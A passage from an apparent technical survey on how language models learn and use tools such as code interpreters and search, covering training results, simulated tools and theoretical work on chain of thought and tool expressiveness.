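ToRL's prompt asked the model to combine reasoning with programs, and Search-R1's prompt explained how to search and allowed the model to search as often as it liked, so neither model discovered its tool unprompted. The share of ToRL's answers that contained code rose from about 40% to 80% within the first 100 training steps. Search-R1's answers first became shorter as the model dropped filler, and after about 100 steps it began to search more. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reports a similar growth in tool use among base models that learned to run Python from outcome rewards alone, with better results for larger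 models and for those allowed more interactions.

ReTool's model had already learned to write code by imitation, and reinforcement learning changed how it did so. By the end of reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of answers contained code, the programs were almost five times as long, and the first one came earlier in the answer. The average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, as the model used programs for calculations it had been writing out in text.

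In one example from ToRL, the model had to work out which numbered balls a person had drawn from a set of twelve. It reasoned its way to 2, 10 and 13, although there was no ball 13. It then wrote a program to verify the answer, got 3, 10 and 12, and corrected itself. Rechecking the same reasoning without a tool often fails to catch such errors. But this is only one example, and the share of code that the model wrote after its final answer, purely to verify it, fell during training.

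**Correcting code.** Feng and colleagues give a similar example in which their model called a function, `greedy`, that it had not defined in that program, and the interpreter returned an error. The model wrote that the functions had to be in the same scope, added the definition, and ran the program successfully. The imitation examples were not designed to teach this. But Qwen2.5's earlier training presumably included a lot of text about debugging, so the rewards may have brought out an ability it already had. Theory and experiment both bear on whether training with tools can take a model beyond what it could already produce.

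Tool calls slow training, which limits how much practice a model gets. ToRL's main runs allowed one call per answer, so the model couldn't fix a program and run it again. Allowing a second call raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds. Without any calls, a step took 118 seconds.

### Why a model that reasons well may ignore its tools

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, published in May 2026, starts from models that had already learned to reason at length in text. The researchers gave them a Python interpreter and 100 difficult problems from BeyondAIME, with four attempts at each. Qwen3-4B-Thinking called the interpreter an average of 0.07 times per attempt, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking almost never called it. The larger model's accuracy still fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, apparently only because the prompt had changed.

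The paper's own figures don't support its view that this fragility is limited to thinking models. The 30B model without a thinking mode made 1.38 calls per attempt and lost even more, falling from 51.3% to 39.5%.

The researchers conclude that thinking models can't reliably decide when to hand part of a problem to the computer or how to use the result. In one example, the model counts patterns with a formula that should give a whole number, but gets 75.625. It writes a single program at the very end, which repeats the faulty assumptions and rounds the result down to 75, when the correct answer is 88. Reinforcement learning also can't teach tool use to a model that never calls a tool, since rewards can only strengthen calls the model actually makes, so the training begins with imitation.

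GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 were equally accurate as teacher models but used the interpreter differently. GPT-OSS used it on 99.7% of problems, writing short pieces of code that averaged 137 tokens and reused variables from earlier calls. MiniMax used it on 66.4% of problems and wrote longer, self-contained programs. Researchers trained two 4B students, each on 16,000 trajectories from one of the teachers. The GPT-OSS student was more accurate. It made 29.3 calls per problem and wrote about 37,000 tokens, while the MiniMax student made 1.2 calls and wrote about 68,000. Short steps are probably easier for a small model to copy without mistakes.

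The researchers trained students on problems that the teacher solved much more often with the interpreter than without it. These students scored 75.0% on HMMT, another mathematics competition, compared with 69.6% for students trained on randomly chosen problems. The researchers later removed trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens, which raised the score of a student trained on a mixed set from 78.3% to 82.5%.

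**Keeping the ability to work without tools.** The mixed set includes text-only solutions because training the 4B model to imitate only tool trajectories made it worse at working without tools. Its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model had learned so thoroughly to write code and reason from the output that it did so even with no interpreter present, making up the output itself. In one case it repeated a line of code with small variations over 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens. Adding the text-only solutions raised its accuracy without tools to 49.0%.

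Reinforcement learning can fail if a student model has trained too little or too much on its teacher's examples. Student models first copied the form of tool use, making many calls with little benefit. They then learned to use the results, and eventually began to pick up the teacher's quirks. For the 30B model, reinforcement learning worked when it started after 8 passes through the examples but collapsed when it started after 1 or 16, even though the model scored higher on a single attempt after 16 passes than after 8.

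For the second stage, the researchers assembled 4,325 hard problems and presented each one both with and without the interpreter. They rewarded only correct answers, expecting that problems too hard to solve with text alone would lead the model to use the tool. They call the finished models TRICE.

| Model | Tool | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No | 82.5% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
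| TRICE-4B | No | 79.2% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| TRICE-4B | Yes | 96.7% | 86.7% | 71.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | No | 88.8% | 75.6% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| TRICE-30B | No | 89.2% | 81.7% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| TRICE-30B | Yes | 99.2% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 80.3% |

Even without the interpreter, the TRICE models improved on nearly every test, so some of the gain came from the extra training rather than the tool. Comparing each trained model with and without the interpreter isolates the tool's effect more cleanly. On BeyondAIME, the interpreter added 12.8 points for the 4B model and 11.5 for the 30B model, while training alone had added 4.2 and 5.1. The researchers used another model to classify the code by purpose and found that the code more often explored small cases or searched through possibilities than did arithmetic.

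### Practising on simulated tools

Training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools requires only a code interpreter and an answer key, but an agent that books flights or edits customer records needs thousands of different tools. Real services are expensive, private or too slow for millions of practice runs, so developers often simulate them.

For *Kimi K2*, the developers collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools and used a language model to generate over 20,000 more, in fields such as financial trading and robot control. They generated thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for each with criteria for success. Language models simulated the users. A simulator returned the results of tool calls, including occasional failures, and kept track of their effects so that later calls would reflect earlier changes. Another model judged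 each trajectory against the criteria, and only the successful ones went into the imitation stage.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 60 on Tau2, the customer service benchmark, after training on 161,608 simulated samples with no reinforcement learning for tool use. Training on simulated data remains common. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used a language model to generate tool results because the live tool servers available to its developers were too unstable at scale. Before generating a result, the model checked that the call had all the required arguments and that their types were correct.

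A simulated information tool can teach a model to pick the right tool, fill in its arguments and carry a booking number from one result to the next, even though the booking doesn't exist. A simulated computing tool is riskier, because its output has to be right. A language model simulating a Python interpreter could get a calculation wrong, and training could then reward the agent for relying on the wrong result. The Kimi developers ran code in real sandboxes and used the share of tests passed as feedback. *MUA-RL* (2025) also combined the two approaches, using simulated results for some training examples and real servers for others.

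MiniMax built many of its coding tasks from real changes to public software projects. Each task came with a working copy of the project and tests suited to the kind of change. Bug fixes had some tests that failed before the fix and should pass after it, and others that passed before and should still pass. The second set catches an agent that breaks something else while fixing the bug. For new features, MiniMax relied mainly on the tests the original programmers had added with the feature.

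### Moving tool knowledge into the weights

All of these methods teach a model to use tools described in its prompt. In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to remember the descriptions, so that the prompt doesn't need to contain them. They gave each tool its own token in the vocabulary. The model learned to produce the token when shown the tool's documentation, to reproduce the documentation when shown the token, and to make the right call for a given request. They then trained it with imitation learning and with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct format, tools and arguments.

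The resulting model got 74.1% of calls exactly right for tools in its training examples and 57.2% for other tools. The best systems that instead looked up documentation got 62.7% and 51.7%. On a separate benchmark, the scores were 26.0% and 17.5%. The trained model's speed stayed constant as the number of tools grew, because its prompt did not get longer. With more than 100 tools, it was faster than a model that read the documentation.

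The model needed further training to handle new tools. It got 15.5% of calls to one group of them right before that training and about 60% after it, while its score on the old tools fell by 2 points. Rewording the names and descriptions of existing tools lowered its score only from 61.3% to 58.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute this small drop to the model reading documentation before it fills in the arguments, so the result may be weaker evidence of what the weights had learned.

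What moved into the weights here was the manual. The model still had to send each call to a real tool and wait for the result. How much of a tool's *work* could follow depends on the tool:

- **Computing tools** are candidates, although a model would still be slower and less reliable than a calculator on large numbers.
- **Fixed collections of facts** can move into the weights in part. Qwen2.5 had almost certainly read much of Wikipedia during its original training, yet searching a 2018 copy still raised its average in Jin and colleagues' experiment from 27.6% to 43.1%.
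- **Tools that return new or private facts** cannot. No amount of earlier training can supply today's weather, a customer's current balance or the result of running a test on a file the model has not read.
- **Tools that act** cannot either. A model may know exactly how a booking system works, but a room stays unbooked until something sends the request.

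## What tools add in theory

How much a tool can add depends on how much a model can already do by writing intermediate steps. Computer scientists have worked this out for the transformer, the design behind most language models, by asking which problems it could solve with ideal weights.

### Answering at once

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A model with 40 layers that answers immediately can't work through a chain of 1,000 dependent steps unless it does many of them in parallel.

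Theorists compare such a model to a fixed-depth circuit of simple logic gates. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length $n$. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than $\log n$. With fixed precision, it can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, the same class without majority gates. Circuits in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

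A harder example is tracking one of five cups in a row through a list of $n$ instructions, each of which rearranges the cups. A person would apply the instructions one after another. A parallel machine can take fewer steps by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve the problem for lists of every length.

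### Writing one step at a time

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the main theorem states that $T(n)$ written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with $T(n)$ gates:

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n)]$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits of that size can solve, and the right side is the set that a transformer of fixed depth can solve with that many written steps. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The model's position encoding describes the next gate. The model reads that gate's two input values, computes the output and writes it down. Each gate is computed in a new pass through all the layers. Li and colleagues note that this would explain why rows of dots did not help the models of Wei and colleagues, since a dot carries no intermediate value.

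They also trained small transformers from scratch on the rearrangement problem. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved it well, while models that didn't mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one of five positions. A third group learned to predict the same arrangements but could not read them back, and it did no better than guessing. The arrangements therefore helped because the models could compute with them, not just because they provided extra training information.

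The number of steps matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, bound the power of $t(n)$ written steps from both sides:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Time here means steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer can match each machine step with one written step. A Turing machine can solve any problem that a transformer solves in $t(n)$ written steps, using roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps of its own.

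| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer could solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | Everything that a machine with fixed memory can do in one pass over the input, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
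| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

A logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps adds little because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. Ten binary tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 sequences, so 1,024 copies of the circuit can cover them all.

Some of these differences rest on conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is strictly smaller than $\mathsf{P}$ as an open question, and if the two were equal, many of the table's distinctions would disappear. The constructions also use slightly altered transformers. For instance, Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that spreads evenly over the positions it selects and ignores all others.

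The result in the last row of the table shows that a transformer that can write without limit can carry out any computation, so a calculator or interpreter cannot add to the problems it could in principle solve. In the proof, the chain of thought serves as the Turing machine's tape. The model writes down every symbol and every head movement. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what it wrote then. A tool can still supply facts or make a computation practical.

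### What reinforcement learning can reach

A theory of tool use by Lin and Xu (2025), *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, sets out to prove a stronger claim: that tools let a model reach answers that text alone cannot. It starts from the idea of support, the set of all texts $y$ that a model could produce in response to a prompt $x$:

$$\operatorname{supp}(p) = \{y : p(y \mid x) > 0\}$$

Lin and Xu take over an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning without tools. If $q$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards, then

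$$\operatorname{supp}(\pi) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(q)$$

Training can only shift probability among solutions the model could already write, because a solution it never writes earns no reward.

The theorem comes from an early version of *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The revised version points out that softmax, the function a language model uses to turn its scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text is therefore in the support of every such model, so the theorem, though true, rules nothing out. In practice, some correct solutions are still too improbable for anyone ever to see them.

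Researchers therefore use the empirical support, which keeps only texts above some threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\}$$

Reinforcement learning can move a solution across this threshold. Wu and colleagues work out an idealised case in which training raises the average reward while staying as close as possible to the original model. If correct answers have a total probability of $c$ at the start, training multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor:

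$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1 - c + e^{\beta} c}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the training. With $c = 0.1$ and $e^{\beta} = 9$, the factor is 5, and the model goes from being right 10% of the time to 50%. A solution that was twice as likely as another correct one is still twice as likely. In this ideal case the model can never lose a problem it was able to solve.

In practice, training does make models fail on some questions they could previously solve. Wu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its trained version, ProRL-1.5B-v2, at least 1,024 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The trained model solved 48 questions that the original had missed but failed on 175 that the original had solved. This is probably because a real model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can worsen its performance on another. Training still greatly improved success on single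 attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, it raised a related version's single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, although the models before and after training both solved every problem when allowed 2,048 attempts.

### The proof that tools enlarge the reachable set

Lin and Xu prove that for some problems and some threshold $\varepsilon$, the empirical support of a model with a tool strictly contains that of the same model without one:

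$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(q_{\text{text}}) \subsetneq \operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(p_{\text{tool}})$$

They begin with containment. Anything the text-only model can write, the other model can write too, simply by not using its tool.

To show that the tool adds something, they use a random oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers each new question with $m$ random bits and gives the same answer whenever someone repeats the question. Suppose a problem asks for the oracle's output on a given input. A model that can call the oracle copies the output into its answer. A model that can't has to guess all $m$ bits, so its chance of producing the same text is smaller by a factor of $2^m$:

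$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

If the model with the tool succeeds half the time and $m$ is 20, the model without it succeeds about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between those two probabilities separates the two models.

The proof is sound, but it shows less about Python than it seems to. A random oracle is an information tool, because nothing in the model's weights or context determines what it will return. The proof expresses in terms of probability the point that reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealisation of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. But the procedure for computing SHA-256 is public, so a model could work through it in writing. Its chance of success would then depend on how accurately it followed the steps, not on guessing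 256 bits.

The argument for containment also has a gap. It shows that the model with the tool gives every text-only solution a nonzero probability, but the theorem requires a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose the text-only model writes a certain solution 1% of the time, and the other model starts half its attempts with a tool call. The solution may then appear in only 0.5% of its attempts, below a threshold of 1%. A model could avoid this by not using its tool whenever text works better, but Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did worse with an interpreter on problems it could nearly always solve without one.

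### Counting tokens

The argument from cost applies to computing tools directly. Lin and Xu compare what it takes to write a program with what it takes to carry out the same procedure in words. Suppose a model has to count the multiples of 7 up to ten million by checking each number:

```python
count = 0
for k in range(1, 10_000_001):
    if k % 7 == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The program takes about 40 tokens, and a larger limit adds only a few digits. In words, each check needs a line such as "14 is a multiple of 7, so the count is now 2." At 15 tokens a line, the two costs for a limit of $n$ are roughly

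$$\text{cost}_{\text{text}}(n) \approx 15n, \qquad \text{cost}_{\text{code}}(n) \approx 40$$

Code already takes fewer tokens than written-out reasoning at $n = 3$. A model limited to 256,000 tokens would run out after checking about 17,000 numbers in writing, and checking all ten million would take 150 million tokens. With code, the computer still performs ten million checks, but the model doesn't have to write them down.

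To turn this into a theorem, Lin and Xu group all texts that solve a problem by the same algorithm. An algorithm is in a model's feasible support under a budget $B$ if the model can write at least one version of it whose total length is at most $B$. Their proof then takes any algorithm whose written-out steps get longer as the problem grows. For any budget, some problem is large enough that writing out the steps in words exceeds the budget, while a program that carries them out still fits.

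The result is about algorithms, though, and a problem may have more than one. A program can count the multiples of 7 up to ten million by looping through every number. A text-only model can't feasibly write out that loop, but it can divide ten million by 7 and round down to get 1,428,571. Tools change what a model can solve only where nobody knows such a shortcut or the model doesn't find it, as when searching for an input that produces a particular hash.

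Whether code needs only a constant number of tokens also depends on where the data is. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 linear equations, which one call to a numerical library can solve. The system has a million coefficients. Putting them in the prompt would exceed most token budgets, which cover the prompt as well as the tool's input and output. The call uses few tokens only if the coefficients are in a file or can be generated from a short rule.

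### More attempts, with and without Python

Lin and Xu tested their claims by training Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with Qwen3-8B working only in text, and gave each model 256 attempts at each test problem. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 especially hard competition problems.

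| Test | Attempts | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| | 8 | 68.7% | 51.5% |
| | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The AIME results at 256 attempts differ by only two or three problems, so Omni-MATH-512 is more informative. On 15.4% of its 512 problems, only the model with Python succeeded, and on 1.8%, only the text-only model did. The balance was reversed for ProRL, which trained without tools. With 8 attempts, the model with Python did about as well as the text-only model did with 256.

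The text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B without the extra reinforcement learning, so part of the gain could come from training rather than the tool, especially on single attempts. This difference in training matters less at 256 attempts, because that kind of training has tended to reduce the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

The text-only model may still be able to solve the problems it missed. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2% on it, at 95% confidence. The text-only model's score was also rising slowly when the experiment stopped, from 65.8% at 128 attempts to 68.4% at 256. Each attempt was limited to 16,384 tokens, so the experiment measures what a model can solve within a given token limit, which is the subject of the argument about token use.

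One of the sample solutions illustrates that argument well. The problem concerns polygons inscribed in a circle, with $m$ sides of one length and $n$ of another, and asks how many pairs $(m, n)$ up to 100 are possible. The model first worked out in writing that a pair is possible when a certain equation has a solution:

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

It then wrote a short program that checked all 10,000 pairs for a change of sign, and reported the program's result of 940. Writing out the checks would have taken many times the token limit. The search still depended on an equation that came from written reasoning.

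Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well suited each Omni-MATH problem is to computation. The model with Python had its largest advantage on the most computational problems, but it still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on the least computational ones. They attribute that lead to the model using code to try out conjectures. The extra training could also have contributed.

### Models whose memory does not grow

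A transformer can look back at everything in its context, so its memory use grows with every token, which makes long texts slow and compute-intensive to process. State space models, the best known of which is Mamba, avoid this by compressing everything they have processed into a state of fixed size. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tool can change what these models can do in principle.

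Their formal model covers any system with a finite set of states $S$, a rule for updating the state after each token, and a rule for choosing the next token from the state. They ask it to do tasks with many possible answers. For a probability distribution $P$ over answers, they count the fewest answers that together make up a share $\alpha$ of the probability:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\alpha(P) = \min\{|A| : P(A) \ge \alpha\}$$

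A long-form generation task is one where this number grows without limit as the problems get harder. Adding two random $n$-digit numbers is an example, since longer numbers have more possible sums.

Malach and colleagues prove that a model with fixed memory must eventually fail at any such task if it has only written reasoning, or written reasoning and one tool call. Beyond some problem size, its error rate is at least $1 - \alpha$. The proof is by counting. A model with 3 bits of memory has eight possible states, and its answer depends only on which state it is in when it starts answering. If the model is deterministic, it can give at most eight different answers, but adding two single digits can produce 19 different sums. Randomness doesn't help, because the model's best strategy in each state is still to give the answer most likely to be correct.

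More written reasoning doesn't help either, because the model can access its earlier reasoning only through the same state. A single tool call fails for a similar reason. Even if a calculator returned the correct 1,000-digit sum, a model with too little memory couldn't hold the digits to copy them out. Repeated calls solve the problem by letting the model retrieve one digit at a time.

The same paper proves that repeated access to a memory tool is enough for what Malach and colleagues call length generalization, meaning that after training on problems up to some size, the model's error rate is below any chosen level on all larger ones. The tool in the proof is the tape of a Turing machine, a row of cells with a pointer. The model can read a cell, write to it, or move the pointer left or right. At each step, it writes the machine's current internal state as a thought, reads a symbol, looks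 up the rule for that state and symbol, writes the new symbol and moves the pointer. It needs only one rule for each combination of state and symbol. The number of rules is finite, so training on problems up to a certain size can cover nearly all the rules that matter, and the same rules then work at any size.

Both theorems depend on conditions that are far from ordinary practice. Real state space models have large memories, and one with a million bits of usable state would reach the counting limit only at sums of around 300,000 digits, since a decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits. The positive theorem assumes training data that records every step of a machine that solves the task, so somebody must already know the algorithm. The learning method in the proof also matches strings against its examples, which is not how anyone trains a language model.

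The experiments use ordinary training. After training on sums of up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers without an error. Versions trained without written thoughts, without the tool, or with only one tool call hardly generalized. For four other tasks, the table gives the largest problem size at which each model scored above about 5%, along with its score at that size. Pythia is an ordinary transformer, and the Mistral model is a transformer that can look back only a fixed distance.

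| Task | Largest size in training | Mamba | Pythia | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 20 digits (79%) | 13 digits (25%) |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 14 digits (12%) | 20 digits (33%) |
| Evaluating a network of logical operations | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) | 500 nodes (9%) |
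| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 8 disks | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |

These scores don't follow the order the theory would suggest. Pythia's memory grows with its context, so in principle it should be able to do everything Mamba can, yet it generalized far worse. The Mistral model has fixed memory and falls under the same theorems as Mamba, but it also did badly. The three models differ in how well ordinary training taught them the procedure, which the theorems do not cover.

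Malach and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in code repair. They trained Mamba and Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, to pass a missing variable through a chain of up to 16 functions in separate files. Pythia did better on small programs, fixing over 90% of them after training on runs by a coding agent. Mamba did better on programs larger than any in training, but only when trained on examples of an agent alternating between running the code and editing it. Mamba failed on large programs when trained on examples of an agent printing every file and then writing all the changes at once.

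### Absorbing a tool into the model

Whether a tool adds power to a model with fixed memory depends on the tool's own memory. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, prove that such a model can absorb any tool whose memory is finite. If the model has a set of states $S$ and the tool a set of states $M$, a larger model can keep track of both at once by using pairs $(s, m)$. Where the original model would have called the tool, the larger one works out the tool's new state and its reply by itself. The extra memory comes to about

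$$\lceil \log_2 |M| \rceil \text{ bits}$$

plus a small constant. A tool that only tracks whether the input has an odd or even number of ones has two states, so absorbing it takes one bit.

The logarithm of a tool's number of states can still be large. A tool with a kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ states, and the logarithm of that is 8,192 bits, which is the whole kilobyte. To absorb a tool, a model must therefore have room for everything the tool can store, as well as learn its rules. A Python sandbox with a gigabyte of memory is also finite, so in principle it adds nothing that a large enough model could not do alone, but nobody would build a model that large.

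The theorem also requires the tool to have a finite list of commands and replies, and to read the input one symbol at a time with its finite memory. Without the second requirement, a tool with a single bit of memory could start out holding the answer to a problem that no computer can solve. The tool's replies must also depend only on the input and the commands it receives. A search engine that returns today's news does not meet this requirement, so the theorem gives no reason to think a model could absorb one.

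Zubić and colleagues prove that a model with fixed memory becomes Turing complete when it can read, write and move along an unlimited tape, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can. To simulate a machine with a set of internal states $Q$ and a set of tape symbols $\Gamma$, the model needs only $\log_2|Q| + \log_2|\Gamma|$ bits of its own memory, up to a constant factor, because the tape holds the rest.

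They illustrate the gap with the task of deciding whether two strings of $n$ bits are equal. Without a tool, the model needs at least $2^n$ states. There are eight strings of three bits, so a model with seven states must be in the same state after reading two different ones, say 011 and 101. If the next string is 011, the model gives the same answer in both cases, and one of the answers is wrong. With the tape, one small model can compare strings of any length. It marks a bit in the first string, carries its value to the second, compares it with the matching bit, marks that bit too and goes back for the next. Although the number of states grows exponentially without a tool, $2^n$ states amount to only $n$ bits of memory, enough to remember the first string.

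In this construction, the model writes no reasoning. Malach and colleagues had their model write the machine's current state as a thought before each call, whereas Zubić and colleagues keep the state in the model's activations and allow only tool commands and output. In theory, then, a loop of tool calls and results doesn't need a chain of thought. The tape serves much the same purpose as a chain of thought, because the model writes intermediate results on it and reads them back later. In the addition experiment, though, the models trained without written thoughts hardly generalized, so computations that are possible without written thoughts may still be very hard to learn.

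Neither result covers an ordinary transformer with an unlimited context, whose own text already serves as a growing memory. Real context windows are finite, however, and Malach and colleagues point out that a transformer that sees only a fixed length of recent text counts as a model with fixed memory. A long-running agent is in a similar position once its harness starts to cut old history, but it can then use files on disk as external memory, like a Turing machine's tape.

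### Possible steps and reliable ones

These theorems all assume that the model never makes a mistake. They show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and Zubić and colleagues explicitly exclude learning and practical performance from their claims. Even a small error rate compounds over a long computation. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't notice or repair its mistakes, it completes $N$ steps correctly with probability $p^N$. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that is about 90% for 100 steps and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

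The calculation applies to tool calls as well as written steps. To compare two strings of 1,000 bits, the model with the tape makes about two million moves, each a separate call, in addition to its reading and writing. If it averaged one mistake per million calls, it would complete the moves without error only about 14% of the time. A Python interpreter can compare the strings in a single call if they are in a file. The interpreter has less memory than an unlimited tape and is less powerful by the theory's measure, but the model has far fewer steps to get right.

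## Can tool calls replace written reasoning? The experiments

A model with the right weights and an unlimited tape could compute anything computable through tool calls alone, without written reasoning. Experiments test whether real models can also do without it. The simplest ones remove either the reasoning or the tools and compare the scores.

### ReAct: reasoning, acting or both

Yao and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022 on Google's PaLM-540B model, without changing its weights. They wrote a few example runs by hand, with thoughts, actions and observations, and put them in the prompt. They then deleted the thoughts from the examples to get a version that only acted, and the actions and observations to get one that only reasoned.

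Two of the four tasks, HotpotQA and FEVER, depended on facts from Wikipedia. In FEVER, the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The other two were ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A model can't make progress in either without acting, so neither has a score for reasoning alone.

| Task | Answering at once | Reasoning only | Acting only | Both |
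|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.7% | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER | 57.1% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | – | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop | – | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

Adding thoughts to actions improved results on all four tasks, though by only about two points on the two factual ones. Adding actions to thoughts improved results on FEVER but slightly worsened them on HotpotQA. The search tool was deliberately weak and returned either the first five sentences of an article or the next sentence that contained a given phrase.

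To see why the tool did not help more, the researchers read 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. Invented facts or thoughts caused 56% of the wrong answers when the model only reasoned, and none when it used the search tool. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of the failures with the tool, compared with 16% without it, and the model often repeated the same thought and action in a loop. Another 23% of the failures with the tool came from searches that returned nothing useful.

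Switching between the two methods gave the best scores. On FEVER, the model wrote 21 separate chains of thought and searched Wikipedia only if no answer appeared in at least half of them. This scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for always taking the most common answer.

To see which thoughts were useful, the researchers ran another ALFWorld test in which the model could comment only on the state of the house and what it still had to do. The best score fell from 71% to 53%. The model could no longer break a goal into parts or guess where an object was likely to be, such as a lamp on a desk. The observations contained neither the parts of the goal nor the likely locations, so more feedback could not replace these thoughts.

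These results come from a model prompted with only a few examples, and training can change which method works best. When the researchers only prompted smaller PaLM models, the combined method was the worst of four on HotpotQA. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs, it was the best.

### A solver in place of written steps

A computing tool tests replacement more cleanly than Wikipedia does, because it adds no facts. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles that each show a row of 8, 12 or 16 numbered items and a target order. The only legal move is to swap two neighbours. For example, a model can turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 by swapping the first pair to get 1, 3, 2 and then swapping the last pair.

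The puzzles need very little search, because repeatedly swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order always reaches the target in the fewest possible moves. Long puzzles are hard because the solver has to keep track of the row.

In one condition the models wrote out every swap and the row it produced. In another they could call a solver that finds the shortest solution. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% in writing and 76% to 94% with the solver. GPT-4o's scores show how the gap grows:

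| Swaps needed | In writing | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

Guo, Wu and Yiu explain the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, they put the chance of a mistake at step $i$, if every step so far has been right, at

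$$\epsilon(i) = 0.02 + 0.001\,i$$

The chance of getting through $m$ steps without a mistake is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\epsilon(i)\right) = \exp\left(-0.02\,m - 0.001\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

For 22 steps, the two terms are 0.44 and 0.253, which add up to 0.693, and $\exp(-0.693)$ is almost exactly 50%. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, the model would have had a 64% chance of success. The deterministic horizon is the paper's term for the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%, and it lies between 19 and 31 swaps for the twelve models. By the same formula, GPT-4o stays at least 95% reliable for only about two steps.

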